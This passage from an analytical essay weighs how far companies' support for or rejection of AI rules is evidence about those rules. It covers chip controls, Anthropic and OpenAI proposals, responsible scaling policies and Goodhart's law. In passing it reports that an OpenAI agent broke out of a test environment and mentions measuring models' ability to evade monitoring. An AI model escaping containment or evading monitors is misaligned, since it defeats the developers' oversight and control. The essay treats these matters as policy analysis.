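Most of the problems with the chip controls so far have come from how officials wrote them. They chose a technical test that Nvidia could design around within weeks, and they regulated the movement of chips when they were concerned about their use. Both shortcuts were understandable, since customs officers can inspect a crate more easily than a cloud account, but neither follows from the argument that China lacks computing power.

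Changes in the technology, such as the growing value of the H20 and the shorter delay that a given shortage now causes, explain some of the rest. A clear error in the research is harder to find, but the most likely one is that analysts underestimated what Chinese factories could do with equipment they already had. The 2022 rules aimed to stop China from producing advanced chips at 14 nanometres or below, but in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China. One phone chip doesn't show that China could make enough AI chips to meet its needs, and the demand for rented American chips suggests that it couldn't.

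Moonshot's expectation provides one test of the central claim. If the company loses its rented chips and still releases major models as often as before, compute matters less to Chinese AI than supporters of the controls believe. Longer gaps between releases would support their view, unless Moonshot had run short of money or good ideas.

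## Adoption by those an idea constrains and by those it benefits

Nvidia's chief executive calls the chip export controls a failure, while Anthropic's defends them, and each man's view suits his company's interests. Such interests matter when adoption is used to judge the quality of an idea, because that inference assumes adopters have reason to prefer sound work. An adopter that stands to profit from an idea has a reason to accept it even if the work behind it is poor, while one that stands to lose has a reason to look for faults.

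Some invented numbers show how much this can matter:

| Adopter | Adopts good ideas | Adopts bad ideas | Likelihood ratio of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from the idea | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Loses from the idea | 30% | 5% | 6 |

Of the funder's 100 reports, 20 are good and 80 are bad. The party that gains would adopt 18 of the good ones and 64 of the bad ones, so a report it adopted would have a 22% chance of being good. The party that loses would adopt 6 good ones and 4 bad ones, so a report it adopted would have a 60% chance. Most of the difference comes from the losing party adopting only 5% of the bad reports. If it adopted 15% of them, it would be only 2 times as likely to adopt a good report as a bad one, instead of 6 times.

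### Advice against an adviser's own leanings

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, modelled a rational decision maker who must rely on imperfect advice. He showed that in some reasonable circumstances she should consult people who share her leanings, even if their advice is no easier to get than anyone else's.

For example, a senator thinks a bill is 75% likely to be good and will vote for it unless that estimate falls below 50%. A neutral adviser recommends 70% of good bills and 30% of bad ones. If he advises against this one, her estimate falls only to 56% and she still votes for it, so his advice can't change her vote. Another adviser likes bills of this kind and recommends 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. If he advises against it, her estimate falls to 27% and she votes no. Consulting him raises her chance of voting correctly from 75% to 81%.

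Myers (1998) applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of harm that a neutral adviser's advice would not reveal. A company that accepts a costly rule resembles the senator's second adviser, except that the company is biased against the rule and unexpectedly accepts it.

This works only if the adviser says what he thinks, and an adviser who knows how the senator will interpret his advice may tailor it. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who weighs a well-informed but biased adviser against a less informed one who shares her aims. As the biased adviser's bias grows, she may drop the less informed one to keep him truthful, but if it grows far enough, she replaces him.

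American courts apply a similar principle to testimony. They usually exclude second-hand statements, but they can admit one from an unavailable witness if it was so damaging to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if it were true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception to the damaging parts of a statement, because a confession that also blames somebody else may mix truth with self-serving lies. Similarly, if a company supports a bill with one clause that constrains it and another that protects it, only its support for the first clause should count as a statement against its interest.

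### Other reasons to accept a constraint

A company may accept a rule because it imposes little burden. Suppose half of companies' commitments impose no burden, and companies make those as readily as a party that gains would. An observer who can't tell which commitments are burdensome would see companies adopt 60% of the good ideas and 42.5% of the bad ones, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 1.4.

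In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objects that since August 2025 EU law has required much of what he described. Promising what is already compulsory in Europe does add little burden. But the European duties she lists are testing, risk reduction, security and incident reporting. Amodei also promised to give outsiders desks and nearly the same permissions as internal risk staff, and to let them publish what they find. These commitments could burden Anthropic if it keeps them.

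A company gives up more by delaying its own work than by making an appeal, because its rivals keep working. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. But outsiders can't check the original schedule, and one purpose of the delay was to protect the model's weights from theft, which Anthropic would want to do anyway.

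Amodei also asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, replied that the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return. Slowing down unconditionally would be a stronger sign of conviction, but a company may sincerely believe that a shared slowdown would help and that slowing down alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

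Rules can also hurt rivals more than they hurt the company that supports them. A compliance programme that costs $20 million a year takes 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion and 20% if it earns $100 million. The larger company also pays, but it may win customers from the smaller one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and legislators who know they lack expertise ask those companies for it.

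The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists had moral reasons for supporting laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, while bootleggers supported the laws because closed shops left them the Sunday trade. Someone who assumed that any restriction on alcohol must hurt people who sell it would misread the bootleggers' support.

The bootleggers' support doesn't count against Sunday closing either, since the Baptists' arguments are as good or bad as they were without it. DuPont, the largest maker of the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, resisted limits on them for years and then backed international limits in 1986. The science was right, but DuPont's change of position was weak evidence about it because the company was well placed to sell substitutes.

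A company may also support a mild rule to avoid a strict one. Suppose a mild law would cost it $10 million and a strict one $100 million. The company expects a 30% chance of the strict law if Congress doesn't pass the mild one first, and a 5% chance if it does. Its expected cost is $30 million without the mild law and $14.5 million with it, so it would gain by supporting a law that constrains it. An observer who compared the mild law only with the status quo would wrongly conclude that the company was acting against its own interest.

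Critics suspect Anthropic of doing this. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and fears that it could forestall stronger regulation.

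Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied that the risk threshold came from existing California law. He also said that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any law that doesn't limit state regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that California's threshold was already a compromise, and that overriding state laws in return for such a weak federal standard is unacceptable. Whether Anthropic acted against its interests depends partly on what Congress would pass without the draft, which nobody knows.

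The 17 AI policy experts whom Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) had similar worries. They mainly feared that industry influence in the United States would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers take up, came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, and companies' influence over academic research in 10. A channel that experts mention often isn't necessarily effective, and 17 people can't represent the whole field. But the interviews suggest asking what a company's proposal might displace, as well as whether it would hurt smaller rivals.

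### Who would bear a threshold of 10^25

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended that federal rules cover AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers of such models test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The rules would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

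Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the lower threshold may affect his company more than most developers. He believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models would fall between 10^25 and 10^26. A rival whose main models all exceed 10^26 would face the same duties under either threshold. But McCandlish acknowledges he can't see other developers' figures, IT之家 reports.

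Sacks thinks the burden would fall on smaller developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the 10^25 threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models. Smaller firms and independent developers would therefore face costs that rich companies can absorb more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

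The revenue and spending tests address much of this objection. An independent developer with neither $500 million in AI revenue nor $1 billion in research spending would have no duties under the published proposal, however much compute it used. Amodei made the same general point in August, when he told a critic that Anthropic tries to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is also weaker now, because four days after he made it, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below even 10^26.

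His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss, because if a law fixed the limits in dollars, more companies would exceed them as the industry grew. Small companies could also suffer indirectly. Many start-ups build their products on large companies' models, and the large companies might raise prices or stop releasing models for free.

McCandlish's claim is weak for a different reason, because he counts the models a rule covers rather than the money companies would spend to comply. Anthropic already publishes test results for its new models, so a requirement to do so would cost it little, even if it applied to every Claude model. A rival that doesn't already publish such results might pay more, even if the rule covered fewer of its models. A rule can therefore slow all frontier companies while slowing Anthropic the least.

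Evidence that could settle the dispute includes:

| Evidence | Would support McCandlish | Would support Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that meet both the compute test and a financial test, now and in forecasts | A few large AI developers | Many start-ups |
| Compute used for each developer's models | Anthropic has unusually many between 10^25 and 10^26 | Smaller developers have most of the models in this range |
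| Extra spending needed to comply, as a share of revenue | Higher for Anthropic than for most developers | Much higher for small developers |
| Prices and availability of models that start-ups build on | Little change under similar rules | Higher prices or fewer free models |

Researchers could already gather some of this evidence in Europe by asking small developers what compliance has cost them, since the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has no revenue test. Without such figures, Sacks seems mostly wrong about the direct burden on small developers, and McCandlish may be right about the number of Claude models and still be wrong about the cost.

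Either way, Anthropic's support for 10^25 should have a likelihood ratio well below 6. The company wrote the proposal, so it could choose constraints it could easily accept. Its acceptance of a rule drafted by a critic would be stronger evidence of the rule's quality. Sacks invests in start-ups, so he isn't neutral either, and his opposition should count for little beyond the reasons he gives.

### Limits measured by perplexity

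On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but companies would need evidence of adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people must keep control as AI becomes more capable.

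OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and perplexity depends on the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better prediction means lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's loss, which researchers measure after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

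Whether a company acts against its interests by proposing a limit on its own models depends on its position among its rivals. A limit that applies to every company first stops the one whose models predict text best. The limit would give OpenAI's rivals time to catch up if OpenAI is ahead, and would give OpenAI that time if it is behind. Readers can't tell from published scores which company is ahead unless the companies test their models on the same text.

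The proposal also omits the details that would make it burdensome. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI has acted at some disadvantage to itself in other ways. By its own account, it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a test environment. It also published its perplexity scores, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for accepting this disadvantage.

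Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises. First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Second, a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Third, a limit on loss alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

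Kaplan's first objection is relevant to OpenAI's motives as well as to the measure. OpenAI made some of its largest gains through reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would leave it free to make more. This doesn't prove that OpenAI chose perplexity for that reason, and Anthropic has an interest in criticising a rival's measure. But anyone with access to both models can check whether o1 is more capable than GPT-4o. Along with the third objection, Kaplan admits that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, and Anthropic gains little by admitting this.

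Kaplan suggests tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, in addition to loss. These measures would constrain Anthropic too, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has committed to a number. OpenAI's support for perplexity limits would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI named a limit just beyond its current best model, let an outsider do the measuring, and promised to keep to the limit even if its rivals did not.

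### When the constrained party refuses

Rejection by a party that would lose from an idea is only weak evidence against it. With the invented numbers above, such a party rejects 70% of good ideas and 95% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.74. A report with a 20% chance of being good would still have a 16% chance after the rejection. Rejection by a party that would gain is stronger evidence. Such a party rejects 10% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones, so its rejection would lower the same report's chance from 20% to 11%. If start-ups opposed an exemption that legislators had written for them, the legislators should find out why.

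In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Signing would have committed Meta to following the Code, so its refusal alone is weak evidence about the Code's quality. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also weak evidence, because the Act binds these companies whether they sign or not and the Code gives them a recognised way to comply. Meta's reasons are more useful, because a lawyer can check whether the Code goes beyond the Act.

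Companies often know better than anyone else what a rule would cost and whether engineers could implement it. They also have the strongest motive to exaggerate, so their specific objections are worth checking, but their general warnings deserve much less weight.

When opponents of a proposal can't find specific faults in it, that can count in its favour. Suppose a company with a large legal and technical staff opposes every rule that would cost it money, and finds a serious, checkable fault in 80% of the bad rules and 30% of the good ones. A good rule is then 3.5 times as likely as a bad one to have no such fault found (70% against 20%). If a rule had a 20% chance of being good beforehand, the company's failure to find a fault raises that chance to 47%.

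## When a policy adopts the name of an idea without its content

Damien King runs the Caribbean Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Jamaica. At a conference in 2025, he described a minister who enthusiastically endorsed one of its reports but carried out none of the recommendations over the next seven years. *Think tanks and impact* (On Think Tanks, 2025), which recounts his talk, also mentions a survey in which 70% of think tanks claimed direct policy influence. King could have claimed such influence on the day of the endorsement, and it would have taken years to prove him wrong.

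A government or company can adopt a policy under an idea's name but leave out something the idea needs, which is harder to notice than a failure to act. Influence is a sign of good research only if the adopted policy matches what the researchers proposed, because otherwise its adoption is evidence about a different proposal.

### How to check fidelity

Fidelity is how far an adopted policy keeps the parts of an idea that the argument for the idea depends on. To check it, an evaluator can list those parts, look for each in the adopted text, and then find out whether people do what the text requires.

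A part belongs on the list if the argument fails without it. Suppose researchers propose that inspectors visit restaurants every year and close the dirty ones. A city that inspects every 18 months instead has changed a detail, but one that takes away the inspectors' power to close restaurants has removed the owners' main reason to clean their kitchens, even if it still calls the result an inspection scheme. California did something similar when it kept a compute threshold but removed the official who could have adjusted it.

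The evaluator should list the idea's essential parts using what the researchers wrote before anyone adopted it. If she relies on later accounts, supporters can explain away any failure by claiming that some missing detail was essential all along.

A concept with many defining features fits few cases, and a scholar who wants it to fit more can openly drop some of those features. In a 1970 article on comparative politics, the political scientist Giovanni Sartori objected to scholars who instead applied a word to new cases without admitting that it now meant less, which he called conceptual stretching. Someone counting the companies that have "adopted" an idea can easily make the same mistake, because a looser definition gives a higher count.

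People may also ignore a policy whose text is faithful to the original idea. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because respectable organisations are expected to have them, then keep those policies separate from daily work and avoid close inspection. If they are right, fidelity should be lowest where outsiders reward an organisation for having a policy but can't see whether its staff follow it.

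In a 2008 review of evidence from more than 500 studies, Joseph Durlak and Emily DuPre found that prevention programmes for young people had effects at least two to three times as large when staff delivered them well. They also found that programmes often worked when staff delivered about 60% of what the designers intended, and that few reached more than 80%, so it is unrealistic to expect perfect fidelity.

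But a percentage can mislead when each part of a policy depends on the others. Suppose an AI company has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous ability in a new model, an 80% chance of then admitting that its safeguards are inadequate, and a 90% chance of then stopping until they are ready. Its policy will stop about 58% of dangerous models. If the company keeps the first two parts but weakens the third to 20%, the policy will stop about 13%.

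### Responsible scaling policies in 2023

In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), an AI company makes further development conditional on safeguards that match what its models can do. Anthropic (2023) published the first one on 19 September 2023. It covered catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths. A week later, ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explained the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

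Nobody knows when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so under an RSP a company keeps testing for such abilities and continues development only while its safeguards are good enough for the abilities it finds. METR expected this to appeal both to people who fear AI and to people who think it is too early to worry, because development stops only if the danger appears.

The argument depends on four parts. Capability thresholds specify which abilities call for more protection, such as guiding a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Required safeguards specify the protection, such as security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model. A commitment to pause applies if the company reaches a threshold before its safeguards are ready. Outside checks let others see whether the company is keeping its word, which matters because the company would lose money by admitting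 that it had crossed a threshold.

METR allowed one exception to the pause. A company could continue if it believed that its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic also treated the pause as essential, writing in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP is our commitment to pause". It was less specific about safeguards for distant dangers. It had not yet written the measures for its fourth safety level, but promised to do so before its models reached the third.

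### The four parts in later texts

The idea spread quickly. By October 2023 the British government had published guidance on "responsible capability scaling". *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, assessed Anthropic's policy against that guidance. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice then wrote such frameworks into regulation.

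| Text | Capability thresholds | Required safeguards | Commitment to pause | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an exception for dangerous rivals | Yes |
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Yes | Yes, but unwritten for distant levels | Yes, except in an "extreme emergency" | Limited |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Yes, set by each company | Yes, in general terms | Yes, if safeguards can't keep risks below the thresholds | Companies explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |
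| Twelve company frameworks (December 2025) | In 9 | In all 12 | In 9 for release and 8 for development, often with discretion | All mention accountability, but few have independent oversight |
| SB 53 (2025) | Companies describe their own | Companies describe their own | No | Companies describe how they use third parties |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes, set by each company | Yes | Yes, if risks are unacceptable | Yes, with exceptions |
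| Anthropic's current policy (July 2026) | Yes | Existing ones only; stronger ones are recommendations | Only in certain competitive situations | Required in narrow circumstances, or if a body that oversees the company asks |

The Seoul commitments kept a strong form of the pause, in which signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. But by December 2025 only 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

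Two assessments from December 2025 give very different impressions of the twelve frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which elements appear in each document and finds "accountability" in all twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve got zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

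Both can be right, because METR asked whether a framework addresses a subject, while Stelling and colleagues asked what it commits the company to. Their findings on pausing development are compatible for the same reason. METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" for such steps and often don't specify who makes the final decision. A company that says only that it "may consider" stopping still uses the vocabulary of an RSP, but nobody can tell in advance what it will do.

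Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They don't measure fidelity to the 2023 idea, because the criteria include much that METR never proposed, and a young industry would be expected to do badly compared with nuclear power. But an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

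SB 53 gives the frameworks legal force but doesn't determine their content. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and California can fine the developer up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require the framework to include a promise to stop. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a strict one exposes them to fines they could otherwise avoid. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

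The EU Code is the most faithful of the later texts. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and they usually have to bring in independent evaluators. However, the companies decide what is acceptable. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it.

### Anthropic's rewrite

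On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post by Williams and Freund, explains the main changes. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. It promised to keep its existing safeguards, but turned more demanding ones, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a list of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead.

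Anthropic's reason was that one company can't make AI safe alone. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July still commits the company to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close behind. In the second, strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which seems at least as likely, Anthropic has promised only to "strongly consider" pausing.

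People disagree about how much changed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on other companies. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

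The old promise had an exception, which Anthropic had already widened. In 2023 it applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it applied whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions still required Anthropic to stop unless it could justify continuing, whereas now it may continue unless it finds strong evidence about its competitors that would require it to stop.

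The new policy in effect turns METR's exception into the normal rule and keeps some of the conditions METR attached. If Anthropic relies on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead when the risks from AI are high, it must explain this in a Risk Report, describe what it did to encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

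### What Anthropic did in practice

Anthropic has promised to maintain filters that stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that these filters had been off for 11 months in its work with contractors, affecting 133 million exchanges (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, so the danger was probably smaller than one would expect from the number of exchanges. Still, nobody could have found this gap by reading the policy. The public learned of it from a Risk Report, in which Anthropic must now describe such lapses under a newer part of the policy than the promise to maintain filters.

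Anthropic has also allowed an outside check that its policy did not automatically require. The policy requires an external review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic had not concluded that any model crossed the threshold, but it gave METR an unredacted copy of that month's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July.

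The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. Readers can't judge for themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers.

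On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In 2023 METR had given AI that automates AI research as an example of a danger so hard to contain that a company might commit to pausing indefinitely. Anthropic's current policy instead calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, and reports that an outsider reviews.

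Anthropic has carried out at least some of this. One of its plans at the threshold is to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it achieved this for its biological weapons filters in October, almost three months early. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A company can evidently stop without having promised to, but it then chooses when and for how long.

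### First step, correction or dilution

METR called RSPs a first step and expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough. It hoped that other companies would soon write their own RSPs and that the companies' experience would help governments make rules for everyone. Much of this happened. Eleven companies followed Anthropic, and lawmakers in California and the EU drew on their frameworks. A defender of RSPs can reasonably argue that an incomplete policy in 2024 was worth more than a complete one that no company would sign.

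Dropping part of an idea can also correct a mistake. Williams and Freund were unhappy about the loss of the pause at first, but came to think it was better to be honest than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have honoured. They also say the old policy created a perverse incentive for a company to insist that it hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one would mean an expensive pause. Anthropic's admission in November fits this argument, since it came after the company had made the admission much less costly, but the company might have made it anyway.

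Supporters of an idea tend to call any change they like a correction, so an evaluator needs a more objective test. She can start by asking whether the company identified what it removed and gave a reason that others can examine. Anthropic did both in 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening when there is no record of changes.

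She should then ask whether anything else serves the purpose of the missing part. Risk Reports describe a danger publicly, which may lead a government to act, but they do not stop a company from building the model. METR argued that a pause would limit the danger and give the company a reason to finish its safeguards in time. Anthropic's published goals may partly provide that reason, but nothing in the new policy reliably limits the danger.

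In March 2025 Anthropic gave up its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the previous one. On 14 May it narrowed its third security level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it announced that it was applying that level for the first time. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level didn't depend much on insiders stealing a model, and it may be right. But a company that relaxes a requirement days before having to meet it should expect people to check its reasons closely.

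Defenders who call a policy a first step should be able to name the next one. For Anthropic, the next step would be a law that makes every leading developer stop when its safeguards are inadequate, because that would solve the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. Its chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have let the government block a model, but critics considered the conditions far too narrow. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy will look more like a correction if the company campaigns for a law with a workable power to stop development, and more like dilution if it settles for one that mostly requires disclosure.

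Anthropic may also restore some of what it removed. 凤凰网 reports that in early November the company was considering a revision to keep people in control of the development of its most advanced models. For now, the rewritten policy is more honest about what Anthropic will do but promises less protection.

### What a policy's results then show about the idea

Low fidelity makes a policy's results much less informative about the idea behind it. Suppose a policy that faithfully applies a good idea succeeds 80% of the time, and one that faithfully applies a bad idea succeeds 30% of the time. Suppose also that a policy which only borrows an idea's name succeeds half the time, whether the idea is good or bad. Someone who starts out 50% confident in an idea should update as follows:

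| | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is certainly faithful | 73% | 22% |
| The policy has a 20% chance of being faithful | 55% | 45% |

If an AI model causes a disaster at a company with a safety framework, critics will probably conclude that responsible scaling doesn't work, even if the framework never committed the company to stop. Supporters may claim success after ten years without a disaster, even if no company ever reached a point where its framework would have made it stop. Neither outcome would be much evidence for or against METR's proposal.

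The number of companies with frameworks is also hardly any evidence that they think they should pause development, though it is some evidence that they find safeguards sensible. All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, which companies need anyway to avoid scandals and lawsuits. The pause would cost them far more, and only eight frameworks had conditions for halting development, which were often loosely worded. Anthropic has since made its own conditions depend on its competitors.

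The retreat from the pause shows that one version of the idea was too optimistic, the version in which companies would bind themselves to stop whatever their rivals did. METR's proposal didn't rely on this, since it included an exception for dangerous rivals and called for regulation. The voluntary frameworks can't show whether a pause would work if a government enforced it on every developer.

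## What happens when research is funded for its influence

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, it changed an idea that had already been adopted. Researchers can also change their work before anyone adopts it, if they know that adoption will bring them money.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more people base decisions on a social statistic, the stronger the temptation to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

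*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal behind it. The regressional effect comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. A funder that picks the institute with the most adopted proposals will tend to pick one that is both good and lucky, perhaps because a scandal broke the week its report came out. The extremal effect appears at very high values, where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal may not hold. A report with 20 policy citations may well be better than one with five, but a report with 300 may be cited so often for some other reason, such as a memorable number like Reinhart and Rogoff's 90%.

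The causal effect occurs when somebody raises the measure without affecting the goal. If good reports tend to lead to meetings with ministers, a funder might pay a public affairs officer to arrange more meetings, which would not improve the reports. The adversarial effect occurs when people exploit the measure for their own aims. An institute that hears what a ministry is about to announce could quickly publish a report recommending it, then list the announcement as uptake.

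*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was about. The objection has some force, because a funder that only selects influential institutes doesn't change how they work. It just has to expect less quality than their influence suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest of the four problems to solve, since Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. The same reasoning can't correct for a change in researchers' behaviour that the funder doesn't know about.

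### A model of quality and reach

Suppose an institute's influence is the sum of two independent parts: the quality of its research and its reach, which covers contacts, publicity and luck. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and one unit is the standard deviation of quality. Then for any institute

expected quality above average = influence above average × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of reach)

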